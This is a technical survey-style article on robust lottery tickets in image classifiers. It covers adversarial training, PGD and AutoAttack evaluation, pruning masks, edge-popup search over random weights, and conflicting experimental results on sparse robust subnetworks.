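# Robust lottery tickets and robust subnetworks found without weight training

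## Adversarial robustness, pruning masks and the kinds of lottery ticket

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples are mostly right. The trained network tends to be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to its input, and engineers can often delete nine in ten of its weights with little loss of accuracy. Research on robust lottery tickets looks for sparse subnetworks, which keep only some of the weights, that can withstand such changes to their inputs. Some of this work looks for them inside networks whose weights are still random.

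### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is a natural input altered slightly in a way that makes a network misclassify it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network correctly classified 99.2% of the unperturbed test images, but 6.4% of the same images after a simple one-step attack.

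A threat model defines "slightly" by specifying which changes the attacker may make. It also specifies what the attacker knows. This field usually uses the l-infinity threat model, in which the attacker may alter every pixel of the image, but none by more than a fixed amount ε (epsilon). If δ is the perturbation, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers write ε = 8 for 8/255 of that range, about 3%. The attacker normally also has the weights and can compute gradients with them, which makes the attack "white-box".

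Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a specified type and strength. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's true robustness at that strength, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of a robust classifier as a single optimization problem:

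$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch, it builds perturbed inputs that raise the loss, then takes an ordinary gradient step in the weights on those inputs.

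For the inner problem the standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. From a random starting point inside the allowed region it repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every pixel moves by the step size α. The projection Π then returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed region 𝒮. PGD-20 takes 20 of these steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which broke the MNIST network above, takes a single step of size ε.

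The evidence that PGD is strong enough to stand in for the true maximum is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. Training against FGSM did not make networks robust to PGD at large ε, because they overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM's single step produces.

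For their main result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a widened residual network (a ResNet, an architecture with shortcut connections between layers) against PGD with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8. Its natural accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at the same ε was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached a natural accuracy of 95.2% with natural training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points. On the same adversarially trained network, robust accuracy was about ten points lower under PGD-20 than under FGSM. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

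Robustness also turned out to require large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though natural training of the same architectures produced accurate classifiers. Repeatedly doubling the number of filters lowered the adversarial loss. Pruning makes networks smaller, so one would expect a sparse robust network to be harder to obtain than a sparse accurate one. However, the capacity experiments covered only narrow networks, which differ from wide networks with most of their connections removed.

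### Masks and where the weights come from

A mask is a string m of zeros and ones, one entry per weight. Multiplying weights and mask entry by entry, written θ ⊙ m, leaves the weights marked 1 as they are and sets the others to zero. Sparsity is the share removed, and the remaining ratio is the share kept, so a network at 90% sparsity has a remaining ratio of 10%. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of pruning methods that aim at robustness, state pruning as the search for the mask with at most k ones that gives the lowest loss. With the attacker's maximization put inside, the robust version reads

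$$\min_{\|m\|_0\le k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

where ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask and the sum runs over the n training examples. No one can solve this by trying every mask. A toy layer of 1,000 weights already has around 10²⁹⁹ masks that keep exactly half of them. Gradient descent does not apply directly either, since a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1 with nothing in between. Practical methods therefore use a rule of thumb, such as dropping the smallest weights, or they attach an adjustable number to each weight and optimize that instead.

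The formula also leaves open where θ comes from, and this splits the subject into separate questions:

- Can a masked network be *trained* to be robust? The surviving weights start at their original random values and adversarial training then updates them.
- Is a masked network robust with its *random* weights, exactly as the initialization left them?
- Is a masked network robust with weights taken from an *already trained* network, natural or adversarial, and not updated again?

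A mask that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another. The original lottery ticket hypothesis concerns whether a masked network can be trained to high accuracy, while the strong lottery ticket hypothesis concerns whether it is already accurate with its random weights.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

For years, engineers trained a dense network, deleted the small weights and then trained a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Training the sparse architecture from scratch usually gave worse accuracy, so pruning saved computation only after the dense network had been trained. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the sparse network needed the right initial weights. Suppose a dense network with initial weights θ₀ reaches its lowest validation loss after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m,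 with far fewer ones than there are weights, such that the subnetwork starting at θ₀ ⊙ m reaches its own lowest validation loss in at most j steps, with test accuracy at least a. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

Their method for finding one is a loop:

1. Initialize the dense network at random and save the initial weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Remove a fixed percentage of the surviving weights, those with the smallest magnitude.
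4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values in θ₀, and go back to step 2 with the smaller network.

One-shot pruning goes through the loop once, while iterative magnitude pruning repeats it several times, which produced smaller winning tickets. Each round is a full training run, so pruning 20% of the remaining weights per round takes ten runs to get down to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original weights.

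On a small fully connected MNIST network, Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network, and that tickets kept their advantage until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. When they kept the mask but drew new random weights, the network learned more slowly and lost accuracy early in the pruning. At 21%, the ticket with its original weights learned 2.5 times as fast as its reinitialized copy and was half a percentage point more accurate. The advantage therefore depended on combining the mask with the original initial weights.

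The method worked less well on larger networks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loop found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1. It found some at 0.01, but the best reached a natural accuracy of only 89.5%, against 90.5% for the dense network trained at the higher rate. Gradually warming up the learning rate closed that gap at a rate of 0.03, but none of the settings tried worked at 0.1. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes later work that changed step 4 instead, rewinding the weights to an early stage of training rather than to the initialization. This is a looser notion of a ticket, because the starting weights have already been trained on some data.

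### Strong tickets

The use of random weights grew out of an attempt to explain why the pruning loop works. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and performance dropped at most pruning levels. They argued that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training was already pushing towards zero. Setting these weights to zero moves them further in the same direction, so applying the mask has part of the effect of training.

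If so, a mask should improve a network that has had no training, and it did. An untrained network classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly. Applying the mask from an ordinary magnitude-pruning run to the random initial weights raised accuracy to nearly 40%. A criterion that favoured large weights whose sign had not changed during training gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign raised these to 86% and 41%.

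Zhou and colleagues then optimized the mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, drew a random mask from these probabilities on every forward pass, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent while keeping the weights frozen. When they also rescaled the weights to compensate for the missing ones, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, against 97.7% for ordinary weight training, and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, against 78.3%. These are the best results over all pruning levels, so they slightly overstate the masks' performance, but the accuracy gap to a trained network was small. The method gave no direct control over sparsity.

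Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, turned this into the conjecture that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that, with no change to any weight, matches a trained network with the same number of parameters. A subnetwork that performs well although its weights were never updated is called a strong ticket. They argue that if a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network, and there are S subnetworks, then the probability that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which goes to zero as the network gets wider because S grows so fast. This is only an intuition, because subnetworks of one network share most of their weights and are far from independent draws. Proofs came later, first for accuracy and then for robustness.

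### Edge-popup, step by step

Ramanujan and colleagues devised edge-popup, the search method used for most robust tickets with random weights, to find strong tickets. It gives each weight a score. The forward pass uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and training changes only the scores.

Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights, each multiplying an input of 1, and the search keeps two of them. The target for the neuron's summed input I is 1, and the loss is ½(I − 1)². The scores select weights 1 and 2, so I = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the loss is 0.845.

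The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. A score affects the output only through a keep-or-drop function that is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which treats this function as the identity on the backward pass. The gradient for a score is then the gradient at the neuron's input, times the weight, times the incoming signal. In the example, the gradient at the input is I − 1 = −1.3, and each score's gradient is −1.3 times its weight, even for the two weights left out of the computation. With a step size of 0.1, the scores change as follows.

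| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (never changes) | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score before | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| In the mask before | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gradient for the score | −0.65 | 1.04 | −0.39 | −0.78 |
| Score after | 0.965 | 0.596 | 0.639 | 0.278 |
| In the mask after | yes | no | yes | no |

Weight 2's score fell because the weight was pulling the neuron the wrong way. Weight 3 would have helped, so its score rose, just enough to overtake weight 2's. Weight 3 "pops up" into the subnetwork in place of weight 2, the neuron's input becomes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.02. Weight 4 would have helped more, but its score started too low. If training repeated the same example, weight 4 would overtake weight 3 after about sixty more steps.

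Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth and the swap changes the neuron's input only a little. A larger change can raise the loss. If weight 3 had been 3.0 instead of 0.3, the same update would have swapped it in and raised the loss to 3.125.

On CIFAR-10, subnetworks that kept between 30% and 70% of the weights were the most accurate. Near 0% too few weights remain, and near 100% the subnetwork is almost the whole random network, whose outputs are random. The number of possible masks is also largest at 50%. Widening the random network improved accuracy even when the subnetwork's size stayed constant, and in a wide enough six-layer convolutional network, a subnetwork with half the random weights matched the trained dense network. On ImageNet, which is much harder, a random Wide ResNet-50 contained a subnetwork of 20.6 million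 weights with 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. The full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% after training. The ImageNet result depended heavily on the distribution of the random weights. Weights with one fixed magnitude per layer and random signs gave 73.3%, while Gaussian weights gave 67.95%. All of these are natural accuracies, measured on images without adversarial perturbations.

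Edge-popup users must choose in advance what share of each layer to keep, and existence proofs don't help with that choice. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, count more than 18 million possible combinations of layer shares for a three-layer network of 950 weights. In their tests on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, edge-popup reached 77.7% accuracy at 90% sparsity and 60.6% at 95%. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning, applied to the same untrained weights at 90% sparsity, reached 64.2%, which shows that a mask meant for weights that will be trained is not necessarily the best one for untrained weights.

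In this literature, "without training" means that no weight is updated. Ramanujan and colleagues froze even the batch-normalization parameters, which rescale the signals between layers and which many pruning methods leave trainable. But they optimized the mask on labelled data for 100 epochs, as long as they trained the ordinary networks in the comparison, so information about the task enters through the choice of which weights to keep. The same search produces robust scratch tickets when it uses adversarial examples instead of clean ones.

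### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy can be high because the network resists perturbations or because the attack failed for some other reason. One such reason is gradient masking (unrelated to pruning masks), in which the defence deprives the attack of useful gradients and a vulnerable network looks robust. In PGD, for example, if the gradient at an image is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so the update leaves the image unchanged and the attack fails even if an adversarial example is close by. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because part of the computation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable; stochastic gradients, which come from randomness in the network or its input; and gradients that explode or vanish over a very long computation. The problem was widespread in 2018, when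 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported attacks that got round seven of nine defences accepted at a single leading conference that year. Stochastic gradients are a particular concern for defences that switch at random between tickets. Researchers have developed specific tests for masking.

AutoAttack is the usual safeguard against an evaluation that is too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks and fixed all their settings so that nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two of them are versions of PGD that need no hand-set step size. APGD-CE maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR maximizes a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's output scores, which can otherwise make gradients vanish. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation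 that changes the label. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. That makes AutoAttack much harder to pass than PGD-20, but its attacks are the same for every defence, and an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence can still do better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), therefore lists each model's robust accuracy under both AutoAttack and the best attack known.

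## Iterative magnitude pruning under adversarial training

Frankle and Carbin trained on clean images throughout their search for winning tickets. The same procedure can use adversarial training instead, both in every pruning round and when training the final subnetwork. A robust winning ticket must match the dense network in both natural and robust accuracy. Papers from 2019 and 2020 disagree about whether such tickets exist, partly because they use the same name for rather different experiments.

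### A test in which small networks failed

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, wanted robust networks small enough for phones and embedded devices. Small networks often fail under adversarial training, so they started with a large network and pruned it while adversarial training was still going on. Their method, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps two copies of the weights in each layer i. One copy, θᵢ, can take any value. The other, zᵢ, has to respect the sparsity limit. The algorithm repeats three updates:

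$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|_2^2$$

$$z_i \leftarrow \Pi_{S_i}(\theta_i+u_i),\qquad u_i \leftarrow u_i+\theta_i-z_i$$

The first update trains the free weights adversarially, with a penalty of strength ρ that pulls them towards the sparse copy. The second recomputes the sparse copy by keeping the largest entries and setting the others to zero. The third adds the remaining difference between the copies to uᵢ, so the pull grows where they still differ. The network therefore adapts to pruning during training.

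For the comparison with lottery tickets, Ye and colleagues removed the same share of whole convolutional filters from every layer. This leaves a narrower dense network. They described each network by a width factor w. On MNIST, a network with w = 1 has two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, while w = 16 gives 32 and 64. The largest layer has 12,544w² weights, so halving the width removes about 75% of the weights and quartering it removes about 94%. The attack was PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

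They also trained narrow networks adversarially without pruning, starting either from fresh random weights or from initial weights inherited from a wider network. They used the inherited weights to test the lottery ticket hypothesis. The table gives natural accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Final width | Fresh random weights | Inherited from w = 8 | Pruned from w = 8 | Inherited from w = 16 | Pruned from w = 16 |
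|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 96.19 / 87.79 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.36 / 90.19 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.07 / 89.95 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.64 / 94.66 | 98.87 / 94.27 | 98.42 / 91.63 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | – | – | 98.96 / 95.49 | 99.01 / 95.44 |

At w = 1, every network that inherited its initial weights scored 11.35% on MNIST, the accuracy a network gets by labelling every test image as a 1, the most common digit. Pruning from w = 8 gave a network of the same size with 97.31% natural and 92.16% robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues concluded that inherited initial weights cannot give a small network both robustness and high natural accuracy, and that pruning is essential in the adversarial setting.

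The reported figures support a narrower claim, that the collapses occur only at w = 1 and w = 2. The network with w = 4 that inherited its weights from w = 8 reached 98.64% natural and 94.66% robust accuracy, against 98.85% and 93.51% for the dense network with w = 8. The network with w = 8 that inherited its weights from w = 16 reached 98.96% and 95.49%, against 99.02% and 94.65% for the dense network with w = 16. Each has about a quarter of its parent's weights, slightly lower natural accuracy and higher robust accuracy, so both come close to being winning tickets. The compression ratio does not explain the collapses, because inheritance from w = 4 to w = 2 failed even though it removes the same share of weights as inheritance from w = 8 to w = 4.

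Ye and colleagues ran the inheritance test only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they compared pruning with fresh training using PGD at ε = 8, and the gap was much smaller for a ResNet. At w = 1, the ResNet reached 57.16% natural and 34.40% robust accuracy when trained from fresh weights, and 64.52% and 38.01% when pruned from w = 8. The full-width network reached 82.71% and 49.31%.

### Experiments that found tickets

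In *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues (2019) tested the lottery ticket hypothesis with adversarial training and reported finding sparse, robust networks. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, describe these networks as tickets in simple models, found without harming robustness. They also report that Li and colleagues improved the search with an optimized learning-rate schedule and offered an explanation for why Ye and colleagues had found no tickets.

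Wang and colleagues searched for subnetworks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections. They pruned individual weights by magnitude, ranking them across the whole network so that some layers could lose more than others. They trained with 10-step PGD at ε = 8 and tested with 100 steps at the same ε. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their original random values. Each round had only one epoch of adversarial training before pruning, whereas Frankle and Carbin trained fully in each round. The whole procedure took 240 epochs, nearly all spent on the final subnetwork.

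| Sparsity | Rounds | ResNet-18, natural / robust (%) | VGG-16, natural / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | – | 82.84 / 49.40 | 78.57 / 44.68 |
| 30% | 1 | 84.29 / 45.54 | 80.90 / 45.58 |
| 60% | 3 | 84.03 / 47.99 | 80.05 / 45.56 |
| 80% | 4 | 81.41 / 48.19 | 79.30 / 45.16 |
| 90% | 3 | 70.29 / 47.36 | 78.87 / 45.15 |
| 95% | 3 | 70.29 / 39.35 | 68.48 / 40.10 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept its natural and robust accuracy up to 90% sparsity, but at 95% it lost about ten points of natural accuracy and five of robust accuracy. At 80% sparsity, ResNet-18 was 1.4 points below the dense network in natural accuracy and 1.2 points below in robust accuracy, which Wang and colleagues count as no noticeable loss. But its robust accuracy was lower at 30% sparsity than at 80%, so differences of two or three points may come from the particular run or checkpoint. Its identical natural accuracies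 at 90% and 95% sparsity may be a misprint. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 ticket at 90% sparsity reached 49.43% natural and 21.27% robust accuracy, against 50.50% and 21.13% for the dense network.

In *The lottery ticket hypothesis in an adversarial setting*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Carbin, Gilles (2020) also found tickets, subnetworks up to 96% smaller than the dense network that match it under adversarial training. The size reduction comes early in training. In each architecture, the smallest matching subnetwork was about the same size with adversarial training as without it.

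That conflicts with Wang and colleagues, who observed that their tickets stopped matching the dense network at lower sparsity than natural tickets do. They suggested that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary and therefore more weights. But they took the limits for natural tickets, about 88% for ResNet-18 and 92% for VGG-16, from Frankle and Carbin, whose rounds were far longer, so the lower limit for their own tickets may be a result of their short search. Gilles directly compared training with and without adversarial examples, which is better evidence on this point, and the comparison does not support an extra capacity requirement for tickets.

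### Capacity, pruning rule and schedule

The narrow MNIST networks seem to fail because they are hard to train. A network with w = 1 has enough weights to represent a fairly robust classifier, since one that Ye and colleagues produced by pruning reached 92.16% robust accuracy. Adversarial training from a new initialization rarely found such weights. They tried every combination of seven initialization schemes and three optimizers at w = 1, with ten random seeds each, and 19 of the 21 combinations averaged 11.35% in both natural and robust accuracy. They describe this outcome as a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum.

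Both exceptions used the Adam optimizer. With uniform initialization, the ten runs averaged 78.86% natural and 70.47% robust accuracy. With Kaiming normal initialization, only one run in ten succeeded, and the ten averaged 19.68% natural and 19.02% robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this much worse than pruning. But if the nine failed runs all stayed at 11.35%, the successful one must have reached about 95% natural and 88% robust accuracy, close to the 96.22% and 89.41% they got by pruning from w = 4 to w = 1. Wide networks apparently avoid the saddle point more often, and pruning keeps what they have learned. So if a very small network fails to train from a particular set of initial weights, that is weak evidence against tickets in larger networks.

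Wang and colleagues blame the pruning rule instead. Ye and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer, which can turn a layer that starts with few weights into a bottleneck. Ranking all weights together can avoid this by pruning such a layer less. In other experiments that roughly test this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained dense networks adversarially, pruned them once to 90% sparsity using several rules, and trained the remaining weights further.

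| Rule at 90% sparsity, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, natural / robust (%) | VGG-16, natural / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, ranked across the network | 83.89 / 47.09 | 79.83 / 44.36 |
| Individual weights, equal share per layer | 80.09 / 46.76 | 72.10 / 41.98 |
| Whole filters, equal share per layer | 78.87 / 46.24 | 69.38 / 41.20 |

The pruning rule mattered most for VGG-16. Pruning in equal shares lowered its natural accuracy by almost eight points and its robust accuracy by more than two, and removing whole filters lowered accuracy slightly more. At 60% sparsity, VGG-16's robust accuracies under the three rules were within a point of each other. Ye and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that pruning individual weights preserved accuracy better than pruning filters. The rule therefore probably explains part of the disagreement at high sparsity. It can hardly explain a collapse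 to a single class, because Ye and colleagues also removed whole filters in equal shares and still got accurate networks with w = 1.

The learning-rate schedule may also matter, since Frankle and Carbin needed a low learning rate or a gradual warm-up to find natural tickets in ResNet-18. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) offer a reason in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. Training presents the data in random order and alters images at random, so two runs from the same initial weights can reach unrelated solutions. A standard test considers training stable if the error stays low all along the straight line between the solutions from two such runs.

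Maene and colleagues ran 25 rounds of pruning on ResNet-20, a small residual network, with natural training on CIFAR-10. At the usual batch size of 128, the subnetworks did no better with their original initial weights than with fresh ones. The original weights did give an advantage with larger batches, which average out more of the noise. At intermediate batch sizes, around 512, a ten-epoch warm-up helped. They therefore treat a failed search as a sign of unstable training rather than as proof that tickets are absent. PGD's random starting points add another source of randomness to adversarial training, but neither Ye and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report testing its stability.

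Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sparsity and robustness might go together. A network's local Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves, so a small constant means that a small perturbation cannot change the label. For a network of d layers they bound this constant by

$$L^{k}_{q,x}\;\le\;\|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|_q\prod_{j=1}^{d-1}\|W_j\|_p$$

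Here Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j, w_ŷ and w_k are the final-layer weights for the predicted class and a rival class k, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting weights to zero can shrink the norms on the right, but the remaining weights can grow to compensate, as Maene and colleagues observed over successive rounds of stable natural pruning. A lower upper bound also does not guarantee a lower constant. The argument therefore makes robust sparse networks plausible but gives no estimate of how robust any of them will be.

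### Cheaper ways to find the mask

Adversarial training with 10 PGD steps needs about ten extra gradient computations per batch, and the full pruning loop repeats this training in every round. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, looked for a mask after a few epochs of natural training, which uses no attack. They call their method Robust Bird, after the "early bird" tickets that other researchers had found early in natural training.

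After each epoch, Robust Bird marks the smallest weights for removal at the target sparsity and stores the resulting mask. It then compares the recent masks by Hamming distance, which counts the entries on which two masks differ. Early in training, the ranking of the weights changes a lot between epochs, so the masks do too. Once the recent masks are all within a threshold distance of one another (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), the search stops and adversarial training of the subnetwork begins.

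They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10 and tested it under PGD-20, both at ε = 8. The table compares networks at 90% sparsity. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a separate validation set.

| Network | Best checkpoint, natural / robust (%) | Last checkpoint, natural / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 81.15 / 51.10 | 83.38 / 43.61 |
| Robust Bird | 77.96 / 49.09 | 80.93 / 46.56 |
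| One-shot magnitude pruning | 77.99 / 49.31 | 81.00 / 46.11 |
| Random mask | 75.25 / 47.09 | 78.77 / 44.97 |
| Random mask with calculated layer shares | 81.06 / 49.74 | 81.84 / 48.05 |
| Smaller dense network with as many weights | 77.13 / 46.81 | 78.54 / 45.48 |
| Flying Bird | 79.62 / 50.97 | 82.93 / 48.10 |

Robust Bird was about as accurate as one-shot magnitude pruning, which trains the dense network fully before pruning it. But Robust Bird needed only 17% of the arithmetic operations of dense adversarial training, while one-shot pruning needed 114%.

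Whether Robust Bird matches the dense network depends on the checkpoint. The dense network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 51.10% and then fell to 43.61%, ending 38.8 points below its robust accuracy on training images. This robust overfitting was milder in sparse networks, with a gap of 16.6 points for Robust Bird. At the last checkpoint, Robust Bird's robust accuracy was three points higher than the dense network's, but its natural accuracy was 2.5 points lower. At the best checkpoint, its robust accuracy was two points lower and its natural accuracy three points lower. The best checkpoint is the fairer comparison because anyone with a validation set can stop training early, and there Robust Bird falls somewhat short of a winning ticket. Chen and colleagues report that the gap between training and test images was also smaller under AutoAttack.

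Using attacks during the search did not improve the mask. On CIFAR-100, at 90% and 95% sparsity, masks from natural training gave robust accuracies up to 1.27 points higher than masks from PGD-10 training or a faster form of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues suggest that natural training settles the main pattern of connections sooner. A short search may also be enough, since Wang and colleagues found their masks with one to four epochs of adversarial training.

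The random-mask results suggest that the search may find little more than a good number of weights for each layer. A method called Ideal Gas Quotas calculates these numbers in advance and then picks the weights within each layer at random. Its network had three points more natural accuracy than Robust Bird and slightly more robust accuracy. A random mask without this calculation did worse than Robust Bird on both. These results fit Wang and colleagues' point about bottlenecks, and they leave less of Robust Bird's accuracy to attribute to its choice of individual weights.

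Flying Bird, Chen and colleagues' second method, starts adversarial training with a random mask and updates it every 2,000 steps. Each update removes the smallest weights and restores the same number of masked weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. Restored weights start at zero. At the best checkpoint, its robust accuracy was within 0.2 points of the dense network's, and its natural accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

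### What the initial weights contribute

In natural training, the tickets of Frankle and Carbin depended on both the mask and the original initial weights. There is less evidence on this under adversarial training. Wang and colleagues reinitialized their one-shot pruned networks and report that inherited weights almost always did better when the pruning method chose the structure itself, but not every comparison agrees. For ResNet-18 at 60% sparsity, with equal shares per layer, inherited weights gave higher robust accuracy than fresh ones (48.44% against 46.40%) and slightly lower natural accuracy (82.21% against 82.58%). For VGG-16 at 60% sparsity, with weights ranked across the network, inherited weights gave lower robust accuracy (43.51% against 45.22%) and almost the same natural accuracy (80.26% against 80.23%). The inherited weights had already been through adversarial training, so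 the experiment does not isolate the effect of the initial weights. Wang and colleagues did not repeat it with their lottery tickets.

Ye and colleagues, who argued against tickets, come closest to running that control. They removed whole filters, which leaves an ordinary narrow network, so their networks with fresh weights have the same structure as those with inherited initial weights. At w = 4, inheriting initial weights from a network with w = 8 added 0.5 points of natural accuracy and 3.3 points of robust accuracy, while inheriting from w = 16 added only about 0.3 points of each. At w = 8, inheritance added 0.1 points of natural accuracy and 2.0 points of robust accuracy. A network with w = 2 collapsed when trained from fresh weights, and inheriting from w = 8 prevented this but inheriting from w = 16 did not. The initial weights can evidently help, although these are small networks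 on an easy dataset, and Ye and colleagues do not explain how they chose which initial weights to pass on.

Maene and colleagues investigated why the original weights sometimes help. They tested Evci and colleagues' idea that a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution from which the pruning loop derived its mask. On this account, the initial weights are not especially good in themselves. The mask keeps the weights that were large in the solution dense training reached, and training again from the same initial weights leads back to that solution.

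As a test, they added a term to the loss that pushes each round away from the solutions of all earlier rounds:

$$J_r(\theta)=\frac{\lambda_r}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta_r\in\Theta}\cos^2\big(\theta\odot m,\;\theta_r\odot m\big)$$

Θ is the set of earlier solutions, m is the current mask, and the cosine measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction. With λᵣ = 2, training reached solutions nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, and the tickets lost their advantage over reinitialized networks. Reinitialized networks performed about the same with or without the extra term, so the term did not simply make training harder. When Maene and colleagues pushed the network away from only the most recent solution, it returned to the one before that, and the tickets still worked. With a negative λᵣ, which pulls the network towards earlier solutions, tickets appeared even in training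 that was otherwise too unstable to produce them.

They also measured the angles between the solutions of successive rounds, which were small when training was stable but close to a right angle at small batch sizes or after reinitialization. Along the straight line between successive solutions, the error stayed low at medium sparsity but rose at very low and very high sparsity, so solutions in "the same region" are not always in the same valley of the loss.

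All of these experiments used natural training. If the explanation carries over to adversarial training, the original weights of a robust ticket matter because they lead back to a solution that adversarial training has already found. Finding the ticket would then require the compute-intensive dense training that it was supposed to replace. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ticket adversarially, copied its weights back into the dense network, reset the other weights to their initial values and trained the whole network for another 45 epochs. Starting from an 80%-sparse ticket, VGG-16 reached 81.15% natural and 47.46% robust accuracy, against 78.57% and 44.68% for ordinary adversarial training of the dense network. For ResNet-18, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.2 points. At least in VGG-16, the ticket's trained weights were a better starting point than random ones.

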